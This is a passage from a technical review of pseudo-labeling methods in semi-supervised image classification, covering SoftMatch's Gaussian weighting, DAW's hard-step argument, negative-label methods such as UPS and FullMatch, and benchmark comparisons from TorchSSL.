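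*Do not trust what you trust* tested FreeMatch with pretrained vision transformers, a type of image network. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It also added a penalty that keeps the model's raw score for the top-scoring class from rising too far above the other classes' scores. The table shows FreeMatch before and after this change. EuroSAT is a collection of satellite images.

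| Dataset and labels | Error | Error with penalty | Calibration error | Calibration error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 23.92% | 21.36% | 18.27 | 14.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 16.18% | 16.09% | 11.56 | 10.35 |
| EuroSAT, 20 | 4.74% | 4.30% | 3.49 | 2.82 |
| EuroSAT, 40 | 4.48% | 3.50% | 3.22 | 2.63 |
| STL-10, 40 | 14.88% | 13.18% | 10.49 | 3.74 |
| STL-10, 100 | 8.83% | 8.57% | 5.24 | 3.50 |

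On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, accuracy was about 76%. If the whole calibration gap is overconfidence, average confidence was about 94%, which implies an error rate of about 6% when the actual rate was about 24%.

Training on pseudo-labels causes part of this overconfidence because it raises confidence in wrong labels as well as right ones. This happens whenever the model predicts the same class for both versions of an image, which was soon true of more than 80% of the unlabeled images used in FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. Part of the rise in FreeMatch's cutoff is therefore not evidence that the model is learning.

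Overconfidence is also likely to be worst when labels are scarcest. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that in image segmentation, methods with a confidence cutoff accepted more pseudo-labels, including many more wrong ones, as the number of labeled images fell. A model with fewer labels has usually learned less, but its confidence would suggest that it had learned more.

Better-calibrated models tend to be more accurate, though the connection is loose. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) found a strong but noisy correlation across different settings of FixMatch and another method. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model that is confident about everything becomes better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes. *SequenceMatch* (2023) reports a counterexample on ImageNet, where FlexMatch was more accurate than FixMatch but had a slightly higher calibration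 error (20.55 against 20.14). In the FreeMatch results above, the penalty removed almost two-thirds of the calibration error on STL-10 with 40 labels but lowered the error rate by only 1.7 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

Average confidence can be a useful reference point even if it is a poor measure of learning, because it rises when a model becomes more confident about everything, which offsets part of the change. In the two-Gaussian table, raising β from its calibrated value of 2 to 10 increases the share of pseudo-labels kept from 60% to 84% with the average as cutoff, but from 33% to 86% with a fixed cutoff of 0.95. Like any other cutoff, the average cannot correct a bad ranking of pseudo-labels by confidence.

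Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on a heuristic reading of the model's own predictions. Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) instead use held-out labels to measure how often the model is wrong. They train a small network to produce new confidence scores and then choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies

measured error + 0.25 · √[measured error · (1 − measured error)] ≤ ε

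where ε is the error rate that the user accepts among the pseudo-labels. The added term is a safety margin, so a measured error of 2% passes only if ε is at least 5.5%. They found that a lower ε generally gave a better final model, and that among changing schedules, it was better to reduce ε over the course of training. This supports starting leniently and becoming stricter, with strictness defined by actual errors instead of confidence.

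The drawback is that this approach needs many labels. On CIFAR-10, Vishwakarma and colleagues trained the classifier on 250 labels but used another 1,000 to learn the scores and 1,000 more to set the cutoffs. FreeMatch needs no held-out labels to set its cutoffs, so it can run with the 10 or 40 labels that Wang and colleagues designed it for.

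## SoftMatch: weighting pseudo-labels instead of discarding them

FixMatch gives a pseudo-label a weight of 0 if its confidence is below a cutoff and 1 otherwise. FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust the cutoff during training and set it separately for each class, but they still ignore labels just below it and give full weight to those just above. SoftMatch, by Chen and colleagues, increases the weight gradually with confidence, so doubtful labels stay in training with less influence.

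### Full weight above the mean, a Gaussian tail below it

Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the model's confidence on unlabeled data. The weight is

1, if confidence ≥ μ

exp[−(confidence − μ)² / (2σ²)], if confidence < μ

The second line is the left half of a Gaussian, or bell curve, scaled to reach 1 at the mean. A label one standard deviation below the mean gets a weight of 0.61, and a label two below gets 0.14.

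SoftMatch measures the mean and variance of the model's confidence on each unlabeled batch and smooths them with moving averages. Apart from class-wise adjustments, its mean is the same quantity as FreeMatch's global cutoff. Both methods give full weight to labels above this value, but SoftMatch reduces the weight of labels below it, whereas FreeMatch discards them. The mean starts at 1/C for C classes, so nearly every label has full weight at first. As the model becomes more confident, the mean usually rises and the variance shrinks, which makes the weight fall more steeply below the mean.

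The published setting also divides the variance by four. If the mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a label with confidence 0.90 gets a weight of 0.38 without this division and 0.02 with it. Late in training, SoftMatch can therefore come close to a hard cutoff.

Chen and colleagues chose a Gaussian partly because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. That is a reason to describe the confidences with a Gaussian, but not to give the weights the same shape, because we can't tell from the spread of the confidences how often labels at each level are correct.

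### The weights in the eight-item batch

The invented batch has a mean confidence of 0.80 and a variance of 0.0307. Four items lie above the mean and get full weight, and all four are correct. The others get these weights:

| Item | Pseudo-label | Weight | Weight with variance divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.78 | wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B, 0.70 | correct | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| C, 0.62 | correct | 0.59 | 0.12 |
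| C, 0.48 | wrong | 0.19 | 0.001 |

With the full variance, the quantity is 0.83 and the quality is 0.82. The slope leaves the wrong C with almost no weight in the published setting, but the wrong A is just below the mean and keeps nearly all its weight in both settings. Dividing the variance by four lowers the quantity to 0.70 and raises the quality by less than one percentage point, because most of the weight it removes comes from the correct B and C.

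A hard cutoff of 0.60 does better on both measures, with a quantity of 0.875 and a quality of 0.86, so soft weighting does not remove the trade-off between them here.

### Uniform alignment

With a single mean for all classes, the classes that the model finds difficult get most of the low weights. SoftMatch counters this with uniform alignment, which adjusts each prediction before computing its weight:

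aligned probability of class c = p(c) · (1/C) / (average probability of class c), rescaled to add up to 1

The averages come from the model's predictions on unlabeled data. Dividing by them lowers the probabilities of classes the model predicts often and raises those of classes it predicts rarely.

SoftMatch still takes the pseudo-label from the original prediction, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the wrong labels that alignment can create. Suppose the averages are 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, and the model gives an image A 0.50, B 0.15 and C 0.35. Alignment changes the image's probabilities to A 0.31, B 0.15 and C 0.54. A label taken from the aligned prediction would switch from A to C only because C is rare among the predictions. SoftMatch keeps the label A but, oddly, gives it a weight based on 0.54, the aligned probability of C.

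To see the effect on the batch, assume full predictions for the four lower items and keep the mean and variance unchanged:

| Item | Assumed prediction (A, B, C) | Aligned confidence | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.78, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| B, correct | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C, correct | 0.25, 0.13, 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
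| C, wrong | 0.30, 0.22, 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The correct B outranks the wrong A, but alignment raises both the correct C and the wrong one. Quantity rises to 0.91 and quality falls to 0.81. When the data are unbalanced, aiming for equal class frequencies carries the same risk as FlexMatch's count.

### Two crescents and three ablations

On Chen and colleagues' two-crescent toy problem, FixMatch excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, and about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch used almost all of the points and learned the most accurate boundary of the three. The example favors a lenient rule because the crescents, unlike photographs of cats and dogs, are separated by a gap, and once a model has found that gap, it can use every point with little harm.

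The ablations on image benchmarks are more informative. In one that compared weighting functions, linear and quadratic functions of confidence did much worse than the Gaussian. A truncated Laplace function, which drops more sharply just below the mean, also worked well but less consistently. A linear weight equals the confidence itself, so it hardly separates correct labels from wrong ones. In the eight-item batch, it gives the wrong A a weight of 0.78 and the wrong C a weight of 0.48.

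In another ablation, Chen and colleagues set the mean and variance in advance instead of estimating them, and accuracy fell. This agrees with the FreeMatch results, where average confidence worked better than 0.95 as a global cutoff. Chen and colleagues also estimated a separate Gaussian for each class, but this brought no clear gain over a single one. Uniform alignment already adjusts the weights by class, and a class with few predictions gives noisy estimates of its mean and variance.

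Later methods have reused the rule with small changes. *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling* (2025), a paper on diagnosing machine faults, adopts SoftMatch's definitions of quantity and quality but uses the Laplace shape. In the eight-item batch, that shape gives a quantity of 0.70 and a quality of 0.83, almost the same values as the Gaussian gives with its variance divided by four. *HADUA* (2026), a method for recognizing emotions in people who were not in the labeled data, uses the truncated Gaussian instead of a fixed cutoff of 0.95.

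### Has SoftMatch overcome the trade-off?

Chen and colleagues present SoftMatch as a way to overcome the trade-off by keeping both quantity and quality high. Before alignment, it cannot do this for a given set of predictions any better than a hard cutoff can. The reason is that any weight that never falls as confidence rises is an average of hard cutoffs. In the eight-item batch, SoftMatch's weights match those of a rule that picks its cutoff at random:

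| Cutoff | How often the rule picks it | Labels kept | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 19% | 8 | 6 |
| 0.62 | 40% | 7 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 26% | 6 | 5 |
| 0.78 | 14% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 | 4 |

The C at 0.62, for example, passes the first two cutoffs, which together come up 59% of the time. SoftMatch's weights on correct and wrong labels are averages over these five rows. However heavily wrong labels are counted against correct ones, at least one row does as well as the average or better.

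Gradual weighting can still help someone who does not know which row is best, since an average is never as bad as the worst cutoff. It also avoids an abrupt change in weight when an image's confidence moves from 0.94 to 0.96 between two steps. A rule that trains a better model can also raise both measures over time, because better predictions improve the whole ranking.

Soft weighting reduces the influence of wrong labels more when it gives them much less weight than correct ones. *Pseudo-Label Noise Suppression Techniques for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) measured this difference for a related rule, which weights a teacher's labels by the student's confidence in them. Correct labels got twice as much weight as wrong ones on average, and the weighting improved segmentation in all three settings tested. If 90% of the labels are correct, a two-to-one ratio raises their share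 of the total weight to about 95%. If 75% are correct, their share rises to 86%, which still leaves one-seventh of the weight on wrong labels.

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples* found that returning uncorrected labels to training did harm, which suggests that keeping doubtful labels at all is also risky. SoftMatch keeps such labels uncorrected and relies on their reduced weight to limit the damage.

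### The guarantee of half the maximum quantity

Chen and colleagues prove that the quantity is at least half of its maximum, assuming that half of the labels have confidence above the mean and so get full weight. But confidences are usually skewed. If 10 of 100 images have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 90 have 0.40, the mean is 0.455 and only 10% of the labels lie above it.

The limit still holds, but for a different reason. In this example, the few confident images also increase the variance, so the other 90 each get a weight of 0.95. For any distribution, the labels below the mean cannot on average lie far from it relative to the standard deviation, because their distances contribute to the standard deviation. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, then gives a quantity of at least exp(−½), or 0.61. This assumes that the moving averages match the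 current confidences. If the variance is divided by four, the same inequality gives a minimum of only 0.14, although calculating the worst case directly gives about 0.56.

However, the rule guarantees only the quantity of labels used, not their quality. In the example, it gives almost full weight to 90 labels with a confidence of only 0.40, so it barely filters anything. HADUA describes the guarantee as at least about half of the labels having a nonzero weight. That understates how lenient the rule is, because a Gaussian never reaches zero, so every label has some weight.

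### An argument for the hard step

In 2023, Sun, Mai and colleagues, in *DAW*, asked which weighting function is best and found that it is a hard step. Their subject is image segmentation, and they minimize the sum of two kinds of loss:

E1 = average weight of the wrong pseudo-labels

E2 = 1 − average weight of the correct pseudo-labels

Using every label gives an E1 of 1 and an E2 of 0. A very strict cutoff brings E1 near 0 and E2 near 1. If g₊(p) and g₋(p) describe how the confidences p of correct and wrong labels are distributed, and f(p) is the weight, then

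E1 + E2 = 1 + ∫ f(p) · [g₋(p) − g₊(p)] dp

Each confidence level contributes to the integral separately, so the best weight at each level depends only on the sign of the bracket there. The best weight is 0 where the bracket is positive, meaning wrong labels are relatively more common, and 1 where it is negative, meaning correct labels are relatively more common. An intermediate weight is never better than both extremes. If the two curves cross once, the solution is a cutoff at the crossing point.

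Sun and colleagues approximate both curves with Gaussians fitted to the model's right and wrong predictions on labeled pixels. The crossing point is then the solution of a quadratic equation, and it moves as training changes the curves.

The proof depends on how E1 + E2 counts errors. Each term is a share of its own group, so if correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, admitting one wrong label adds as much to the sum as discarding nine correct ones. The sum also doesn't account for which examples are useful. For the eight-item batch, a cutoff of 0.85 gives a better sum than a cutoff of 0.60 (0.33 against 0.50), even though the stricter cutoff removes every C. SoftMatch without alignment scores 0.68.

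Their ablation used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs, with 92 labeled images. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every pseudo-label | 62.7 |
| Fixed cutoff | 66.9 |
| Cutoff at the crossing point | 68.0 |
| Crossing point with distribution alignment | 68.5 |

This supports an adaptive cutoff over a fixed one but doesn't compare a hard cutoff with gradual weighting. The closest comparison is with AEL, an earlier segmentation method that weights labels by a power of their confidence. On a larger version of PASCAL VOC with 662 labeled images and the bigger of two networks, AEL scored 77.2, FixMatch 74.3 and DAW 78.5. The methods also differ in other ways, so the weighting may not explain the ranking.

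Estimating the curves also requires many labeled examples that the model gets wrong. A single segmented image contains many thousands of labeled pixels, and the model gets some of them wrong. A classifier that has memorized its 40 labeled photographs makes no mistakes on them, so they can't be used to estimate g₋.

### Mixing a cutoff with a slope

Several newer methods combine thresholds with weights. *Improving Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning via Entropy-Weighted Confidence Integration of Anchor-Positive Pairs* (2026) gives confident examples full weight and gives a middle group weights that fall linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum as the entropy of the prediction rises. With a minimum of 0.2, an example halfway along the entropy range gets a weight of 0.6.

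*Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026), which trains a small object detector on a larger model's labels, weights them in the opposite way to SoftMatch. Labels below a cutoff get zero weight, and those above it count in proportion to the teacher's confidence. The method still matches the student's detections to the low-confidence labels, but leaves those detections out of the loss. If it deleted these labels entirely, the student could wrongly learn to treat a real object as background.

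### Using more than the top probability

A rule based only on confidence treats two predictions alike if their largest probabilities are equal. Entropy takes in the other classes too. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) sets the weight to

1 − entropy / log C

This weight is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when the probability is spread evenly over all C classes. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.53, and one of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.03.

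*CoVar* objects that SoftMatch still relies on confidence alone, and it measures the variance of the remaining probabilities as well. The part of its reliability score that depends on this variance, v, is

−log(confidence) + (C − 1)² · v / [2 · (1 − confidence)]

where lower is better. Take two predictions over four classes, both with a confidence of 0.70. If the rest is spread evenly, at 0.10 each, the score is 0.36. If it is 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.60, because one rival class is nearly the only alternative. CoVar uses confidence and variance to divide predictions into a more and a less reliable group, then assigns Gaussian weights from the statistics of each group.

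The entropy rule ranks these two predictions in the opposite order, giving a weight of 0.32 to the one with the even spread and 0.50 to the one with a strong rival. It may depend on the task whether a single strong rival is a warning or a sign that the model has ruled out everything else. CoVar reports clear gains in segmentation but only competitive or improved error rates in image classification, so it is not settled that its ordering improves on confidence.

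*Uncertainty-aware Long-tailed Weights Model the Utility of Pseudo-labels for Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) combines confidence with a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. The paper argues against cutoffs because their values are subjective and a rigid cutoff can discard useful examples when classes are unbalanced.

### Learning the weights from labeled data

Another approach is to weight unlabeled examples by whether training on them helps the model with the labeled ones. *Meta-Semi* (2020) computes the loss of each unlabeled example against its pseudo-label, then looks for the weights that would minimize the loss on labeled data. Training a whole model for every possible set of weights would be impractical, so methods of this kind approximate the best weights.

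*LiST* (2021) applies the idea to text. It uses a single trial update and estimates how a small increase in each example's weight would change the labeled loss after that update. It weights examples that would lower the loss in proportion to their estimated benefit and drops those that would raise it. To a first approximation, an example gets weight when its own update points in the same direction as the update from the labeled data.

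Such a rule doesn't rank labels by confidence, so unlike SoftMatch's weighting, it can reject a wrong label with high confidence and keep a correct one with low confidence. However, it needs extra computation at each step and is only as reliable as the labeled examples. LiST has no separate validation set, so it uses its few training labels to estimate the benefit of each pseudo-label. Once the model has memorized those training labels, their loss is close to zero and hardly changes whichever pseudo-labels the model trains on, so the estimates carry little information.

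## Using low-confidence predictions to say what an example is not

Suppose a model gives a photograph the probabilities cat 0.48, dog 0.45, truck 0.05 and ship 0.02. FixMatch discards the image, and SoftMatch trains on "cat" with a reduced weight. Neither uses the clearest part of the prediction, that the image almost certainly doesn't show a truck or a ship.

A negative label, or complementary label, is a training target meaning that an example does not belong to a given class. Its loss is

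−log(1 − p(excluded class))

Excluding the truck gives a loss of 0.051 and excluding the ship 0.020, for a total of 0.071. These losses are small because the model already gives both classes a low probability. They can be larger on a strongly augmented version of the image. If the model gives the truck a probability of 0.30 on that version, excluding it gives a loss of 0.36.

The update lowers the score of the excluded class and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so cat and dog gain almost equally. The entropy of the original prediction is 1.36 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Ruling out the truck and the ship reduces it to 1.00 bit, but leaves the choice between cat and dog as open as before.

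### Why exclusions are safer and less informative

*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed collecting such labels from people, who can more easily say whether a picture shows one named class than pick the right class from a long list. *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) used the loss above to train on data with many wrong labels. For each image, the method excluded a random class other than its labelled class.

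If a label is wrong with probability r and there are C classes, ruling out one of the other classes at random removes the true class with probability r/(C − 1). With 40% of the labels wrong, that is 4.4% for ten classes and 0.4% for 100. But ruling out one class of 100 still leaves 99. The table assumes all classes are equally likely beforehand and the exclusion is a blind guess. Its last two columns give the information in a correct label of each kind.

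| Classes | Chance that a random exclusion is correct | Negative label | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits |

Training is therefore slower. Kim and colleagues calculated that, at the start of training, a correct exclusion raises the true class's score with a strength of 1/[C(C − 1)], where C is the number of classes. This is 1/90 for ten classes and 1/9,900 for 100, compared with 0.90 and 0.99 for a correct ordinary label. Their network did not converge on CIFAR-100 in the number of epochs that sufficed for CIFAR-10, so they used 110 random exclusions per image at once.

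Ishida and colleagues trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits using only negative labels. Its accuracy was 95.2% with three digits and 57.2% with all ten, partly because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three with any kind of label.

With two classes, the distinction disappears. The probabilities add up to 1, so

−log(1 − p(excluded class)) = −log p(other class)

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the other class. "Not a cat" then means "dog", and a negative label is just as informative as a positive one and just as likely to be wrong. Excluding the less likely class of an uncertain example would have the same effect as lowering the cutoff for positive labels.

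### UPS: a low cutoff and an uncertainty test

Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, introduced uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection, or UPS. It has a high cutoff for positive labels, a low cutoff for negative ones, and a limit on the uncertainty u(c) of each:

positive label for class c: p(c) ≥ 0.70 and u(c) ≤ 0.05

negative label for class c: p(c) ≤ 0.05 and u(c) ≤ 0.005

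To measure u(c), UPS classifies the same image ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and takes the standard deviation of the ten probabilities for class c. Images with a positive label add the usual cross-entropy loss, while those without one add the average loss of their exclusions.

For the cat-or-dog photograph, no class reaches 0.70, but truck and ship both meet the low cutoff. If their probabilities are steady enough, UPS excludes both, with an average loss of 0.036. If the ten values for truck alternated between 0.03 and 0.07, their standard deviation would be 0.02, and UPS would exclude only ship. With two classes, UPS never uses a negative label. A probability of at most 0.05 for one class means at least 0.95 for the other, with the same standard deviation, so the image already has a positive label.

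UPS trains in rounds and restarts the network before each one, as Curriculum Labeling does. The uncertainty test makes the first round of labels much more accurate. These are the shares of selected positive labels that were correct on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 human labels:

| Selection | Cutoff 0.70 | Cutoff 0.80 | Cutoff 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 54.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Confidence after calibration | 64.8% | 70.5% | 77.2% |
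| UPS | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

Once a prediction has passed the uncertainty test, raising the confidence cutoff makes almost no difference. But the comparison doesn't hold the number of selected labels constant, so part of UPS's advantage may come from selecting fewer of them.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the test from that of the negative labels:

| Training | Error, 1,000 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
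|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| Every pseudo-label | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| UPS without the uncertainty test | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| The same, with a calibrated network | 13.68% | 8.09% |
| UPS without negative labels | 9.46% | 6.64% |
| UPS | 8.14% | 6.36% |

Negative labels reduced the error by 1.32 points with 1,000 labeled examples and by 0.28 with 4,000 (Rizve and colleagues' text gives 0.32). The uncertainty test reduced it by at least 5.54 and 1.73 points, respectively. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) also reports that adding the test to FixMatch, without negative labels, improved accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 with 40 labeled examples.

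Negative labels could help only a little, because few images lacked a positive label. After ten rounds with 1,000 labels, 93% of the unlabeled images had a positive label. UPS gave negative labels to 2,988 of the remaining 3,371, or about 6% of all the unlabeled images, and excluded an average of 6.57 classes per image.

Rizve and colleagues also tested UPS with mixup, a common augmentation. They relaxed the two limits for positive labels and left out negative labels, which are hard to define for blended images. With 1,000 labels, the error was 7.30%, lower than the 8.14% with negative labels.

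Negative labels matter more in tasks where an image can belong to several classes. A photograph without a dog may or may not contain a car, so the model needs a separate target for the absence of each class. Rizve and colleagues included negative labels partly for this reason.

### FullMatch: excluding by rank

A low cutoff can exclude the images it is meant to use. In the invented eight-item batch, the assumed predictions for classes A, B and C were 0.25, 0.13 and 0.62 for one C item and 0.30, 0.22 and 0.48 for the other. No prediction reaches the positive cutoff of 0.70 or falls to the negative cutoff of 0.05, so UPS would not train on either item.

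FullMatch excludes classes by rank instead. Chen and colleagues, a different team from SoftMatch's, proposed it in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data*. They observed that FixMatch, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, almost always ranked the correct class among its top five after 100,000 steps, so the bottom five were safe to exclude even when the top prediction was wrong.

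The number of classes that are safe to exclude changes during training, so FullMatch estimates it from each unlabeled batch:

1. Take the top class for the weakly augmented version of every image, whatever its confidence.
2. Find where that class ranks in the prediction for the strongly augmented version.
3. Set k to the smallest number, but at least 2, for which every image's class is among the top k.
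4. Exclude all classes ranked below k for the weakly augmented version, and compute the negative-label loss on the strongly augmented one.

If every image's top class stays in the top two, k is 2, and FullMatch excludes truck and ship for the cat-or-dog photograph. If the top class of any image in the batch drops to third, k becomes 3 for the whole batch, and FullMatch excludes only ship. If it drops to fourth, FullMatch excludes nothing. With two classes, no class can rank below k, so the negative-label loss is always zero.

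The rule is conservative because one unstable image can remove exclusions from the whole batch. However, k measures whether the model's two predictions agree, not whether they are correct. In the eight-item batch, a k of 2 would exclude B for both C items. That exclusion is correct for the first item, which is a C, but the second is an A or a B, and the exclusion is wrong if it is a B.

### The entropy term

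FullMatch adds another loss, called entropy meaning loss, for images that do have a pseudo-label. It pushes the classes that are neither the target nor excluded toward equal shares of the remaining probability. Suppose the pseudo-label is "cat" and the model assigns the strongly augmented image probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.24 for dog, 0.04 for truck and 0.02 for ship. If FullMatch excludes nothing, the target for each of the other three classes is 0.10. If it excludes "ship", the targets for "dog" and "truck" are 0.14 each. Either way, the loss lowers the probability of "dog", the only other class with a substantial probability.

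Chen and colleagues designed this term so that more predictions would pass the same cutoff. On CIFAR-100 test images, it raised the share of predictions with entropy below 0.25 from about 60% to 78%. But it favors the pseudo-label whether or not it is correct, and its effect on accuracy was much smaller, so some of the added confidence is probably overconfidence. The term could also cause errors in a rule such as CoVar's, which treats an even spread over the other classes as a sign of reliability.

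### What the exclusions add

These are the accuracies for FixMatch and for FullMatch, with both new terms:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FullMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 92.53 ± 0.28% | 94.11 ± 1.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 57.45 ± 1.76% | 59.42 ± 1.40% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 77.80 ± 0.12% | 78.56 ± 0.10% |
| SVHN, 40 | 96.19 ± 1.18% | 97.65 ± 0.10% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 98.04 ± 0.03% | 98.01 ± 0.03% |
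| ImageNet, 100 per class | 56.34% | 57.44% |

Adding the same terms to FlexMatch raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 60.06% to 62.60%, so they can help even when the thresholds are already adaptive. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, FixMatch was already so accurate that little improvement was possible.

Chen and colleagues also tested each part on one set of 400 CIFAR-100 labels:

| Training | Accuracy |
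|---|---|
| FixMatch | 57.68% |
| Negative labels only for images with a pseudo-label | 57.83% |
| Negative labels only for images without one | 58.59% |
| Negative labels for all images | 58.67% |
| Entropy term alone | 58.47% |
| Both terms | 59.32% |

Negative labels alone added about one point, nearly all of it from images that FixMatch would have discarded. This gain is smaller than the variation between different sets of 400 labels, though comparing methods on the same set removes some of that variation. The gain is similar to the 1.32 points that Rizve and colleagues found with UPS.

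The gains may be modest because the discarded images tend to lie between two neighboring classes, and exclusions usually rule out only more distant classes.

Chen and colleagues' comparison also includes a version of UPS that *NP-Match* (2022) re-implemented with strong augmentation. This version did better than FullMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels (94.74%), but FullMatch led in the other shared comparisons by about half a point or less. FullMatch also takes less computation because it doesn't need repeated predictions to measure uncertainty.

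### When exclusions fail

Exclusions work best when errors are spread over many classes. Kim and colleagues compared random errors on CIFAR-100 with systematic ones, in which all the mislabeled examples of a class were given the label of one similar class. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 48.20% with ordinary training to 66.39% with their full method when the errors were random, but only from 42.74% to 45.70% when they were systematic. The full method also trains on positive labels and pseudo-labels in later stages, so these figures don't measure the effect of exclusions alone.

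The exclusion rates suggest why the gain shrank. For images of one class, a single random exclusion per image would rule out the classes this often:

| Errors in the labels | True class | Similar class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Systematic | 0.40% | 0.61% | 1.01% |

The true class is equally unlikely to be wrongly excluded whether or not the errors are systematic. But when they are systematic, the exclusions do little to distinguish the true class from the class it is confused with. Systematic errors are not always this damaging. On CIFAR-10 with the same nominal error rate, Kim and colleagues' method still gained almost ten points, from 80.11% to 89.86%, although the errors affected only five of the ten classes.

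Random exclusions carry almost no information when the error rate is very high. With ten classes and 80% of the labels randomly wrong, a random exclusion excludes the true class 8.9% of the time and each other class 10.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues' method failed to converge at this error rate. *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (2023) reduces the risk of excluding the true class by excluding a set of classes that the model considers unlikely, instead of one random class.

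Letting the model choose which classes to exclude brings back confirmation bias whenever it consistently ranks the true class near the bottom. Ishida and colleagues showed that learning from negative labels converges to the best available classifier, assuming every wrong class is excluded equally often. Their guarantee doesn't cover the model's choices, because a model mostly excludes the classes it can already reject easily.

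In *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) give negative labels only to images on which the model's confidence falls below a cutoff set for each class. The cutoff follows the model's average confidence on the labeled images it classifies correctly. They report state-of-the-art results on two face datasets, but their method also changes the network, so those results don't show how much the negative labels contribute.

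*A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead randomly excludes classes other than the top one for every pseudo-labeled image. For the cat-or-dog photograph, a random choice would exclude "dog" a third of the time. If the model is calibrated, the exclusion would be wrong 17% of the time, compared with 3.5% if the choice were only between truck and ship. *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026) excludes more classes when the model is more confident. This is safer, but in Chen and colleagues' ablation, exclusions added little for images that already had a pseudo-label.

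*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) applies negative labels to images that appear to belong to none of the known classes. If an image does come from an unseen class, a negative label for any known class is correct.

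## How much adaptive cutoffs gain, by dataset and number of labels

The closest thing to a fair comparison of FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch comes from TorchSSL, a code library that Zhang, Wang and colleagues released with FlexMatch. It trains every method with the same networks and optimizer for the same number of steps, about a million. Wang and colleagues later used it for FreeMatch, and Chen and colleagues used it for SoftMatch. The table gives the average test error over three runs and the spread between them. The ImageNet results have no published spread.

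| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 ± 0.28% | 4.97 ± 0.06% | 4.90 ± 0.04% | 4.91 ± 0.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86 ± 0.05% | 4.98 ± 0.09% | 4.88 ± 0.18% | 4.82 ± 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21 ± 0.08% | 4.19 ± 0.01% | 4.10 ± 0.02% | 4.04 ± 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42 ± 0.82% | 39.94 ± 1.62% | 37.98 ± 0.42% | 37.10 ± 0.77% |
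| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.03 ± 0.16% | 26.49 ± 0.20% | 26.47 ± 0.20% | 26.66 ± 0.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20 ± 0.12% | 21.90 ± 0.15% | 21.68 ± 0.03% | 22.03 ± 0.03% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97 ± 4.14% | 29.15 ± 4.16% | 15.56 ± 0.55% | 21.42 ± 3.48% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.25 ± 0.33% | 5.77 ± 0.18% | 5.63 ± 0.15% | 5.73 ± 0.24% |
| ImageNet, 100 per class | 43.66% | 41.85% | 40.57% | 40.52% |

(The table omits SVHN, whose unequal classes cause problems for FlexMatch. Chen and colleagues' text puts SoftMatch's lead over FlexMatch at 7.73 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.84 on STL-10, but their own results show the reverse.)

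The FixMatch and FlexMatch figures are identical in all three papers, so the two later papers evidently reused the earlier runs. The papers also share authors. The three should therefore be counted as one body of evidence.

### Large gains with four labels per class

With four labels per class, the best adaptive rule lowers FixMatch's error by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 9.3 on CIFAR-100 and 20.4 on STL-10. With 25 per class, the gain shrinks to 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. With 400 per class on CIFAR-10 (4,000 labels), the gain is 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images.

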